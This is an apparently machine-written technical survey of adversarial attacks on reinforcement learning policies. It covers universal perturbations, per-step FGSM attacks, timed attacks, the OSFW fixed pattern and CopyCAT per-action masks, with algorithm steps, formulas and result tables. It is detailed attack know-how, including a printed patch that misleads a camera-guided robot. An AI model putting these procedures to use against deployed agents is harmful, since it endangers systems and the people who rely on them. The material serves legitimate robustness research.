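# Universal and state-agnostic adversarial perturbations against reinforcement learning policies

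## What a policy observes, and what it means to reuse one perturbation

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern of small changes that alters a neural network's output when added to almost any input. Researchers first computed such patterns in 2016, for networks that label photographs. The idea has since spread to reinforcement learning, where a network chooses actions, such as moving a paddle in a video game or bending the joints of a simulated robot, and may do so many times a second. In this setting the pattern is also called a state-agnostic perturbation, because the attacker adds the same numbers whatever situation the agent is in, or a fixed mask. The attacker does all the optimization before the agent starts, so the attack itself takes only one addition per input.

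Ordinary attacks on neural networks tailor the changes to one input, and it is not obvious that changes fitted to one picture should have any effect on the next.

### The agent and its input

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an input from its environment, takes an action and collects a reward, which in a video game is the change in the score. The total reward over one episode, such as a complete game, is called the return, and training adjusts the agent to increase it. The policy is the function that maps the agent's input to an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable weights. An attacker applies a fixed mask after training, when the weights no longer change. The trained agent under attack is called the victim.

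*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained one network design on seven Atari 2600 games, using an input format that later attack studies kept. A raw Atari frame measures 210 by 160 pixels, and the console produces 60 frames a second. Mnih and colleagues turned each frame grey, shrank it, and cropped it to the 84 by 84 pixels that cover the playing area. They gave the network the last four frames stacked together, or 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. Attack studies usually rescale each number to between 0 and 1, as *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) did in the first attack experiments on trained agents.

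The policy receives a stack of four frames because a single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its velocity (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Several frames let the network infer movement without built-in memory. Much of the attack literature depends on the distinction between an observation and a state. An observation is what the environment sends at one moment, here one frame of 7,056 numbers. A state is the full input to the policy, here four frames. Each frame therefore stays in the policy's input for four decisions in a row, moving from newest to oldest in the stack.

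The network has one output for each legal action, between 4 and 18 in the games that Mnih and colleagues used. In their deep Q-network (DQN), each output is a Q-value, an estimate of the return the agent will get if it takes that action now, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Other training methods produce a network that outputs a probability for each action. The two cases are much alike for an attacker, because in both the attack changes the agent's behaviour if it lifts another action above the top-ranked one. Such a policy resembles an image classifier with actions in place of labels, which is why methods built for classifiers carried over with few changes.

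Nearly every experiment on agents measures performance by return. During training, Mnih and colleagues discount later rewards by a constant factor per step. Attack studies mostly report the undiscounted score, which Huang and colleagues average over ten games. In Pong the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so an agent that wins every point has a return of 21 and one that loses every point has a return of −21.

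### Small changes with large effects

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. The alteration is called the adversarial perturbation. Its size is limited by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any single input value (a bound on the ℓ∞ norm). When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 lets every pixel become lighter or darker by about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, a change people generally do not notice.

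*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such tiny changes matter, and most of the later methods build on its explanation. The simplest possible network multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every input value is shifted by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every shift increases the sum. The total increase is ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight, so it grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays the same size. For an Atari state and ε = 0.01, the effect equals that of switching about 282 pixels of average weight from black to white. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its pushes up and down cancel on average.

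Real networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, and turned the argument into a method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the input, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and J is the loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on x. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each input value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM uses only that direction and moves every value by the full ε. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. In the best-known example, an ε of 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

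The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the output changes to anything else. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong output t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions of FGSM. The targeted version replaces y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss towards t. Against an agent, an untargeted attack makes the victim take any action other than its first choice, while a targeted attack makes it take a specific action.

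A policy comes with no correct labels, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the victim plays well and treated its top-ranked action as correct. For DQN agents, they also had to convert the Q-values into probabilities while computing the attack, because a policy that simply takes the action with the largest Q-value has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a refinement of FGSM, recurs in the work on agents. It takes several smaller FGSM-like steps and pulls the total change back inside the budget after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD central to its study of robust training. PGD has become the standard benchmark for evaluating defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

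*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest perturbation, measured by Euclidean (ℓ2) length, that changes the label, with no preset limit on its size. It replaces the network with its linear approximation around the current input, computes the shortest step across the nearest boundary between two labels, takes that step, and repeats until the real network's label changes. The perturbations were about five times smaller than those of FGSM on some networks and about ten or more times smaller on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. DeepFool was slower, taking 800 milliseconds per image on GoogLeNet compared with 80 for FGSM, on a modest graphics card of the period.

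### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

Every method so far needs the gradient of the victim's network, so it assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the victim's architecture and weights. In the black-box case, the attacker lacks the weights, so Huang and colleagues trained a substitute policy on the same game and computed the perturbation for it, hoping the perturbation would transfer to the victim.

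Besides knowledge, the attacker needs a way to get the perturbation into the victim's input. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes altering observations as among the most studied ways of attacking deep reinforcement learning. Such an attack leaves the environment itself unchanged. In Pong, for example, it alters the image the agent receives but not the ball's flight.

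The state is a stack of four frames, and the FGSM gradient covers all 28,224 numbers in it, so the resulting perturbation changes the three older frames as well as the newest one. The agent stored those older frames in its memory when they arrived. To apply the perturbation as computed, an attacker has to overwrite them there, and do so again with new values at the next decision.

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020), in *CopyCAT*, considered this unrealistic and proposed a read-only setting, in which the attacker can alter incoming observations but cannot rewrite what the agent has stored. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, adopted the same restriction and added that an attacker who could rewrite the agent's memory would not need subtle perturbations. That is a fair point about how realistic an attack is, but a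 study that lets FGSM rewrite all four frames still measures something about how fragile the policy is.

A fixed mask is easy to apply in the read-only setting. The attacker adds the precomputed mask to each frame as it arrives, the agent stores the altered frame, and after four frames the whole stack carries the mask. A per-step attack, which computes a new perturbation for each state while the agent runs, must also finish computing it before the agent needs its next input.

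### One perturbation for many images

The method for finding a pattern that can be prepared in this way comes from image classification. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a paper that appeared in print the following year, looked for one pattern v that would change a classifier's label on most natural images. They stated two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

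The first condition keeps v small, with ξ in the role of ε. In the second, k̂(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x, μ is the distribution of natural images, and 1 − δ is the share of images whose label must change, called the fooling rate. The fooling rate counts changed labels whether or not the original label was right, so an image that the network had misclassified counts as fooled even if v corrects its label.

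The algorithm builds v up from a sample of images, one image at a time:

1. Draw a sample X of images and start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image in X and add the current v. If the label already differs from the original one, go on to the next image.
3. If it does not, run DeepFool on the image with v added, and obtain the smallest extra push that changes the label.
4. Add this push to v and project the result back to the budget. For a limit on each pixel, projecting means cutting every entry of v that has grown beyond ±ξ back to that value.
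5. At the end of a pass through X, compute the fooling rate on the whole sample. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise go through X again.

The procedure is greedy. A push that moves one image over a boundary can move another back, and the cutting in step 4 can undo part of the earlier progress, so the algorithm may need several passes. It looks for a universal perturbation that is small enough, not the smallest one. A network that is vulnerable to one universal perturbation has many others. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the sample and ran the algorithm again, they got a different pattern each time. Five patterns for the same network were nearly at right angles to one another, with normalized inner products of at most 0.1.

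Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the method on six networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The sample X held 10,000 training images, about ten per category, and the test set was the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used. The budget was 10 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the fooling rates they report. Its last column gives the rates when the pattern comes from a different network, VGG-19.

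| Network | Own pattern, images in X | Own pattern, validation images | Pattern computed on VGG-19, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |

The second and third columns differ by less than two points in every row, so the pattern's effect is not limited to the sample. This is the most important result for an attacker, who needs the pattern to work on new inputs outside the sample. Even with a much smaller sample of 500 images, one for every two categories, the pattern for GoogLeNet fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation images.

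Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation changed CaffeNet's label on 85% of the images, while random patterns of the same Euclidean length changed it on 10%. They attribute the difference to regularities in how a network's decision boundaries lie around different images, which allow one direction to cross many of these boundaries.

The last column is less favourable to the attacker. A pattern made for VGG-19 still fools every other network on more than half of the images, but except on the closely related VGG-16, its fooling rate is 25 to 36 percentage points lower than that of a pattern made for the target network. VGG-19 was also one of the better sources, whereas patterns from GoogLeNet fooled VGG-16 on only 39.2% of images. White-box access therefore helps the attacker considerably here, even though the attacker needs it only once, before the attack.

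Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that GoogLeNet assigned most of the fooled images to a handful of dominant labels, although the algorithm isn't designed to produce this. They guessed that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. For a network with a few actions instead of a thousand labels, the counterpart would be a mask that drives the agent towards the same action nearly all the time. An attacker can seek this effect deliberately by computing a per-action mask, which is designed to make the victim take one chosen action whatever its input.

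"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports that retraining helped only a little. VGG-F was trained for five more epochs on data in which half the images carried one of ten universal perturbations. The fooling rate then fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, measured with a new perturbation computed for the retrained network. Repeating the procedure gave a fooling rate of 80.0%.

Other researchers later extended universal perturbations to object detection and to segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to an object. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes this as a sign that universality is a basic property of adversarial examples, independent of architecture. That seems too strong. All six networks in the 2016 experiments were convolutional, meaning they scan an image with small filters. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples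 for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent studies in which universal perturbations designed for such networks showed limitations on vision transformers, a newer family. The Atari agents of Mnih and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues are also convolutional, and much smaller than the ImageNet networks.

### From fooled images to lost points

A classifier handles each image separately, so the fraction of labels a perturbation changes almost fully describes its strength. An attack on an agent is judged by how much it reduces the agent's return. A perturbation can change many of the agent's actions and barely reduce the return, or change only a few and reduce it a lot.

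*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin et al., 2017) illustrates this with two moments from one game of Pong. At step 25 the ball is far from the paddle. A perturbation there has no effect on the reward, since the agent has plenty of time to get into position and hardly prefers one action to another. At step 84 the ball is about to arrive, and a similar perturbation turns "up" into "down", so the agent misses and loses the point. A mask that changed the action at every moment like step 25 and at none like step 84 would have a high fooling rate without reducing the agent's reward, while a mask that did the reverse would have a low fooling rate but could make the agent lose the game.

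The harm from an attack also depends on which wrong action the agent takes. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example from a shooting game, where the best action at one moment is to stay and shoot, which earns a bonus, and the worst is to stay without shooting, which can get the agent killed. An untargeted attack succeeds if the agent takes any action other than its first choice, even one that is almost as good.

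An agent's actions also affect its later inputs. The 2016 algorithm draws its images from a distribution μ that stays the same whether or not v is added to them. But when the mask changes an agent's action, the paddle moves to a different place, the next frame shows it there, and the mask must now work on a state that might never have come up in undisturbed play. One wrong move may lead the agent into positions that it rarely met in training and handles badly, so that errors accumulate. The agent may also recover, if the mask fails on the next few states and there is still time to move back. In either case, states recorded while the victim plays normally, the obvious counterpart of the sample X, are not quite a sample of the states on which the mask will have to work.

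A fooling rate measured on recorded states therefore does not determine how much return the policy loses, and finding that loss requires playing whole episodes with the mask applied. Tekgul and Marchal use both measures. They stop searching once a mask changes the victim's action on 95% of the recorded states, then judge the mask by the victim's average return over ten games.

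## 2017–2019: from a new perturbation at every frame to one reused for the rest of an episode

### A new perturbation for every state

The first attacks on trained agents computed a new perturbation for every state of an episode. Huang and colleagues did this with FGSM, attacking agents that played the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The agents were trained with DQN or with one of two algorithms that train a network to output action probabilities, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). For each pairing of game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights and attacked at most three of the best. In some pairings, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one policy played well enough to qualify, so those results come from a single network.

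A budget of ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. That is about a quarter of one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image, so rounding the altered frame back to that scale erases the change. The network still reacts to the change because it takes decimal numbers as input. An attacker would have to add so small a perturbation inside the agent's software, after the conversion to decimals, because a tampered camera or video cable could not carry it.

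Huang and colleagues also tried other ways of limiting the size of the perturbation. One of them, the ℓ1 norm, limits the sum of all the changes, so the attacker can concentrate them on a few pixels. At ε = 0.001 the limit is 0.001 × 28,224, or about 28, which is enough to switch 28 input values from black to white. For the same ε, this version lowered the return the most. In one Pong frame it added a second ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Such a decoy depends on where the ball is, so it is poorly suited to reuse. The work on reused patterns described below limits the change to each value instead.

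DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially to ℓ∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The return fell less when the attacker computed the perturbations on a substitute policy trained with the same algorithm, and less still when the substitute was trained with a different one. Even then, the loss was significant in most games.

### Attacking fewer frames

To attack at every step, an attacker must compute a gradient for every decision and alter every observation the victim receives. Kos and Song (2017), working independently of Huang and colleagues, asked in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* whether the attacker could do less. They used FGSM with ε = 0.001 to attack an A3C agent playing Pong from 42×42-pixel frames, and compared three attack schedules.

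In the first schedule, the attacker perturbed only every tenth frame, which did little harm. In the second, the attacker again computed a perturbation at every tenth frame but also added it to the next nine. Kos and Song found this "equally effective as the original attack", which computes a new perturbation for every frame. Since the two schedules differ only in this reuse, the old perturbation must have worked on frames it was not computed for. This is early evidence that reuse is possible, although it comes from one game, one training algorithm and one budget, and the perturbation had to last for only nine more frames.

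The third schedule used the victim's value function, which A3C trains alongside the policy to estimate the future return from the current state. The attacker evaluated this function on the clean frame and added a perturbation only when the value was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This schedule perturbed about 120 frames per episode, compared with 125 for the schedule that perturbed every tenth frame, and did far more damage.

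Lin and colleagues approached timing more formally. For every step t of an episode of length L, the attacker chooses a perturbation δ_t and a switch b_t, which is 1 if the attacker uses the perturbation and 0 if not. The aim is to make the return as small as possible while using at most Γ perturbations:

$$\min_{b_t,\,\delta_t} R(\bar{s}_1,\dots,\bar{s}_L), \qquad \bar{s}_t = s_t + b_t\,\delta_t, \qquad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$$

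Solving this exactly is out of reach, since the number of possible schedules doubles with every added step and each action changes the later states. Lin and colleagues replaced it with a rule of thumb based on how strongly the victim prefers its best action to its worst:

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(s_t,a) - \min_a \pi(s_t,a)$$

Here π(s_t, a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a. For DQN agents, Lin and colleagues first converted the Q-values into probabilities. The attacker perturbs the observation when c is above a threshold. In the Pong example of the previous section, c is small while the ball is far away and large just before it arrives. This rule arguably picks better moments to attack than the value function, which can be high when the agent is about to score whichever action it takes.

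Once the rule had selected a step, Lin and colleagues computed the perturbation with Carlini and Wagner's slower optimizer, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen output. The target was the action the victim ranked lowest, and the perturbation budget was 0.007. On five Atari games, with DQN and A3C victims, this strategically timed attack did as much damage as an attack at every step while perturbing 25% of the steps on average. A3C agents were more robust than DQN agents in most games, but not in Pong, one of the games where Huang and colleagues had found DQN particularly weak, so the ranking of algorithms seems to depend on the attack.

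Timing rules reduce the number of altered frames, which makes the attack harder to notice. They save only some computation, because the attacker still has to run the victim's network on every clean frame to decide whether to strike, and then compute a new perturbation for each frame it attacks. An attacker who reuses a perturbation alters every frame but rarely has to compute anything. Kos and Song did this by computing a new perturbation at every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between.

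### One pattern from the first k frames

Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the reuse from nine frames to the rest of the episode. They wanted attacks fast enough to run while the agent acts, and proposed two. One trains a second neural network that produces a perturbation for each state in a single forward pass. The other, the online sequential attack, relies on the similarity between consecutive observations. For example, an attacker could compute a perturbation from the first frames of a robot's video feed and add it to all later frames. Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that such a perturbation will still work on later states, and they connect this idea to the universal perturbations of 2016.

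The white-box version carries the label "obs-seq-fgsm-wb" in the paper, which Tekgul and colleagues later shortened to OSFW. It works as follows:

1. Let the victim act undisturbed for the first k frames of the episode and record its states s₁, …, s_k.
2. For each recorded state, compute the gradient that FGSM would use.
3. Average the k gradients, keep only the sign of each entry, and multiply by ε.
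4. Add the resulting pattern r to every later state until the episode ends.

In the notation used for FGSM, with a_i for the action the victim chose in state s_i, the pattern is

$$r = \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_{s_i} J(\theta, s_i, a_i)\Big)$$

With k = 1, this is the FGSM perturbation of the first state, used for the whole episode. With a larger k, an input value whose gradient has the same sign in most frames keeps that sign in the average, while gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel. The sign function then scales any nonzero average to the full ε, so values whose gradients largely cancelled also change by the full amount, in a more or less arbitrary direction.

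OSFW is much simpler than the 2016 algorithm for image classifiers, which keeps correcting its perturbation until the fooling rate is high enough. OSFW computes k gradients once and never tests the result before using it.

Xiao and colleagues also built versions for an attacker who can query the victim's network but cannot see its weights. These estimate each gradient by finite differences. For every input value, the attacker raises it by a small δ, lowers it by δ, and compares the loss in the two cases:

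$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} \approx \frac{L(s+\delta e_j)-L(s-\delta e_j)}{2\delta}$$

where e_j is a vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. An image of 84 by 84 pixels takes 2 × 84 × 84 = 14,112 queries. To save queries, Xiao and colleagues start with a random selection of pixels, keep those whose gradient exceeds a threshold, query the neighbours of those pixels, and repeat. After 100 rounds this has used roughly 6,000 queries per image. They prove that the search finds more of the large gradients than random sampling would, provided that large gradients sit close together in the image, and they bound the error of the estimate. Neither proof concerns the reuse of a perturbation.

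Reusing a perturbation matters much more to an attacker who must estimate gradients from queries than to one with white-box access. Xiao and colleagues consider FGSM fast enough for real time even when it runs at every step, but they consider a full finite-difference estimate at every step too slow. Attacking 500 frames with a full estimate for each would take about 7 million queries, whereas computing one perturbation from 12 frames, with the search that needs fewer queries per frame, takes about 71,000.

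### How OSFW compares with FGSM at every step

The experiments cover five environments. DQN agents played Pong and the Atari racing game Enduro, and drove a car in the simulator TORCS, where they chose among nine combinations of steering and speed. HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, have continuous actions, and the attacked agents there were trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). The perturbation budgets were 0.005 and 0.01 for the games and robots, and 0.05 and 0.1 for TORCS.

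The 2019 paper shows the scores only in graphs. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) reported them as numbers in a revised version with the same title, published at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The table below gives the TORCS driver's return over its first 500 frames.

| Attack on the TORCS driver | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 571.4 | 571.4 |
| Random noise, added after frame 10 | 581.7 | 583.6 |
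| FGSM, new perturbation at every step | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| OSFW, k = 10 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| OSFW, k = 60 | 22.6 | 17.9 |
| Estimated gradients, new perturbation at every step | 11.9 | 14.9 |
| Estimated gradients, one pattern, k = 10 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Estimated gradients, one pattern, k = 60 | 27.4 | 24.6 |

A pattern computed from ten frames does almost as much damage over the next 490 frames as a new FGSM perturbation at every step. Random noise of the same maximum size does none, so the damage comes from the direction of the pattern. The victim drives undisturbed while the attacker collects frames, and the returns in the table include that stretch. This probably explains the higher return at k = 60, rather than the pattern becoming less effective with more frames.

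These budgets are large, though. FGSM already leaves the driver with almost no reward at 0.05 and does no better at 0.1, so a weaker attack can do as much damage at these budgets. A smaller budget would be needed to see how much strength the attacker loses by reusing one pattern.

Pan and colleagues used smaller budgets in the other environments, but there they report only a black-box version of the single pattern, which they computed from 12 of the first 60 frames using estimated gradients.

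| Environment | ε | No attack | FGSM at every step | Estimated gradients at every step | One pattern, estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −13.0 | −9.0 |
| Pong | 0.01 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −13.0 | −9.0 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8257.1 | 3447.6 | 6173.8 | 8263.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8257.1 | 980.1 | 1273.6 | 1498.4 |
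| Hopper | 0.005 | 3061.4 | 1703.0 | 1731.2 | 1843.5 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 3061.4 | 1687.2 | 1711.3 | 1718.8 |

Here the single pattern is weaker than the per-step attacks in every case. The gap is small on Hopper and large on Enduro, where the agent keeps more than half of its return at ε = 0.005 although both per-step attacks reduce it to 2. On HalfCheetah at the smaller budget, the pattern has no effect. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reusing one pattern, because the pattern is also weakened by a gradient search that uses less compute and by the 60 undisturbed frames. Pan and colleagues describe all of these figures as returns over 500 frames, but the robots' returns without an attack are those that the 2019 version gives for whole episodes of 1,000 steps, so the robot rows probably cover whole episodes.

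The best k varied by game. In the 2019 experiments, 10 frames were enough for a strong attack on Pong, but on Enduro a pattern computed from 160 frames worked better than one from 10 or 60. Xiao and colleagues conclude that in each environment at least one k gives a reasonably good attack. They found it by trying several values, whereas a real attacker would need to know it before the episode starts or test values on earlier episodes.

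### Choosing which frames to average

When every gradient requires queries, an attacker can save queries by averaging over only the most useful frames. Xiao and colleagues ranked the first k frames by the variance of the victim's Q-values across actions and computed the perturbation from the top 20%. This measure resembles the preference function of Lin and colleagues, but variance takes every action into account, not just the best and the worst.

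They support the choice with the paper's only formal claim about which states to attack. It compares two moments, t₁ and t₂, at which an attacker might alter a single observation:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(Q(s_{t_1},\cdot)\big)\ge \operatorname{Var}\big(Q(s_{t_2},\cdot)\big)\;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid \text{attack at } t_1\big]\le \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid \text{attack at } t_2\big]$$

Altering the observation with the larger variance gives the victim an expected return no higher than altering the one with the smaller variance. The proof starts with a victim that takes the wrong action â instead of a at step t and plays well otherwise. Its discounted return falls by γ^t (Q(s_t, a) − Q(s_t, â)), where γ is the discount factor. The proof then assumes that the state with the larger variance also has the wider range of Q-values, and that the victim loses more there.

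Those assumptions do not follow from the variance. Suppose the Q-values of three actions are 10, 10 and 0 in one state and 10, 4 and 4 in another. The variance is larger in the first state (33 against 12), but a victim pushed to its second choice loses nothing in the first state and 6 in the second. An attacker who can reliably force the worst action avoids this problem. Discounting also causes trouble, because a large mistake late in the episode can count for less than a small one early on. The proof handles this with an extra condition that the claim omits. The variance is also defined over a finite list of actions, so the claim as it stands does not apply to HalfCheetah and Hopper.

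Even if the claim held in general, it would be about the states an attacker perturbs. The online sequential attack instead uses the high-variance frames to compute a pattern, which it then adds to all later frames, including those where the choice of action doesn't matter. The case for selecting frames therefore rests on experiments.

On TORCS with ε = 0.05, a pattern from the 12 frames with the largest variance among the first 60 reduced the return to 30.3, close to the 27.4 from all 60 frames. The 12 frames with the smallest variance gave 302.5, so the choice of frames matters. With k = 10, the selection leaves only two frames, and even the two with the largest variance reduced the return only to 400.8. Averaging all of the first ten frames gave 9.4, with fewer queries than 12 selected frames require. On TORCS at least, selecting frames has no clear advantage over starting early and using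 every frame.

### A printed version for a toy robot

Pan and colleagues also ran a test outside simulation. They trained a DQN agent to steer an Anki Vector, a small toy robot with a camera, around a closed playground. The robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, earning 3 points for moving forward and losing 10 for a collision. They used the online sequential method to compute an image that pushes the robot towards the worst action for a given view. To keep the image effective despite printing and imprecise placement, they optimized it over random crops, rotations and changes of brightness and contrast. They printed the image and placed it in front of the robot.

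Over 50 viewing angles from −60 to 60 degrees, the white-box patch succeeded in 55% of cases when it was straight ahead and in 33% to 48% when it was off to one side, above or below. The black-box patch succeeded in 50% of cases straight ahead and in 29% to 38% elsewhere. Unlike the patterns added to Atari frames, a printed patch covers part of the view, and its pixels are not limited by a small ε. The success rates measure how often the patch misled the policy on individual views, so they are closer to fooling rates than to measures of lost return. The comparison does not include a harmless picture in the same place.

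### Why the pattern may fail, and what it costs

OSFW works if the gradients of the later states point roughly the same way as those of the first k. This is plausible in a game such as Pong, where the background never changes, the ball and paddles take up few pixels, and one frame differs little from the next. But similarity between neighbouring frames is not enough, because the pattern has to work on frames hundreds of steps after the last one used to compute it. Those frames may look quite different in a game whose scenery changes. Enduro, where a longer recording helped, may be an example.

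Results from outside the original group support this. Tekgul and colleagues ran OSFW against DQN agents with ε = 0.01 and averaged the results over ten games. In Pong, OSFW reduced the return from 21 to −20.0, with a standard deviation of 3.0, while FGSM at every step reduced it to −21 in every game. The OSFW figures are consistent with nine games at −21 and one at −11. In Freeway, OSFW reduced the score from 34 to 2.0, and FGSM reduced it to 0. On average, OSFW is therefore nearly as effective as a per-step attack, though its pattern works less well in an occasional episode.

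OSFW was less consistent against other agents. In Breakout, its effect on an agent trained with A2C, a relative of A3C, fluctuated heavily, which Tekgul and colleagues attribute to the agent behaving differently from one episode to the next. Results also varied widely against a Freeway agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the researchers suggest that the first k states held too little information to generalize to the rest of the game.

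Tekgul and colleagues point out two practical drawbacks of this design. The attacker has to compute a new pattern from a new recording in every episode, and has to do so while the agent is running. The agent doesn't pause for the k backward passes, so the attacker must either freeze the game or let the agent play on unharmed until the pattern is ready. Xiao and colleagues had classed the attack as real-time, but that is true only of adding the pattern, not of computing it, which took Tekgul and colleagues several seconds in Pong. The attacker can avoid both drawbacks by computing the average from an episode recorded beforehand and reusing the pattern in all later ones, as Tekgul and colleagues did in their variant OSFW(U).

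## 2019–2020: one mask per action, used to steer an agent (CopyCAT)

The OSFW pattern makes the victim abandon the actions it would have chosen, but the attacker cannot control what it does instead. A driving agent, for example, might brake, swerve or drift. CopyCAT, which Hussenot and colleagues presented in 2020, provides this control with a small set of fixed masks, one for each action the victim can take. The attacker computes all the masks in advance and, while the agent runs, picks the mask for the action it wants at each step.

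### From lowering the score to choosing the actions

Besides their strategically timed attack, Lin and colleagues had already proposed an "enchanting" attack, which lures an agent towards a state the attacker has picked. A generative model predicts future states, a planning algorithm uses these predictions to find a sequence of actions leading to the chosen state, and the attacker runs an optimizer to compute a new perturbation for each step. Hussenot and colleagues thought that the video prediction and the slow optimizer required too much computation, and that the goal was too narrow.

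In the CopyCAT formulation, the attacker tries to make the victim take the action that a second policy, the target policy, would choose in each state. The target policy can be a network trained for another purpose or a set of hand-written rules. To drive the victim to a particular place or make it take its worst action, the attacker chooses a suitable target policy.

The workshop paper *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, by Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, tested this idea with a new perturbation for every frame. The attack tried to make a DQN agent playing Space Invaders act like Rainbow, a DQN variant that combines several training improvements and usually scores higher. A single gradient step could move the agent off its preferred action but was not precise enough to make it take a specific other one. Attacks that took several steps per frame, with a limit of about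 1.5 grey levels out of 255 (0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1), brought DQN close to Rainbow's score.

The same paper also tried an untargeted fixed mask. Like OSFW, it averages gradients, but over a whole recorded episode. The attacker then adds the result to every frame of later games. When Hussenot and colleagues limited the mask's Euclidean length to that of a one-level change in every pixel, it made a Rainbow victim play Space Invaders about as badly as a random agent. When they limited the change to each pixel instead, the mask had little effect, even at three levels. The Euclidean version keeps the proportions of the averaged gradient, so the pixels that matter most change most. The per-pixel version, like OSFW, changes every pixel by the full amount, which may explain the difference.

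### Computing the masks

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, combined the two ideas by computing one stored mask per action. The 2020 paper is a revision of this work under a new title, with a changed procedure:

1. Record 10,000 observations while the victim plays undisturbed.
2. For an action a, take a batch of eight recorded observations and add the current mask to each. Compute how the victim's probability of choosing a would change with each pixel of the mask.
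3. Adjust the mask to raise that probability, using Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each pixel separately.
4. Cut the mask back to the budget ε, as in the 2016 algorithm.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with further batches, then do the same for the other actions.

The mask for action a is the solution of

$$\delta_a=\arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{o_t\in D}\Big[\log \pi\big(a \mid f(o_t+\delta,\;o_{1:t-1})\big)-\alpha\,\|\delta\|_2\Big]\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

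Here D is the set of recorded observations, o_t is the newest frame, o_{1:t−1} are the frames before it, and f builds the state from these frames. π(a | ·) is the victim's probability of choosing a. The logarithm heavily penalizes frames on which this probability is close to zero, which discourages masks that work well on most frames but fail completely on the rest. The constant α sets how much reliability the attacker gives up for a mask of smaller Euclidean length, while ε remains a hard limit on the change to each pixel.

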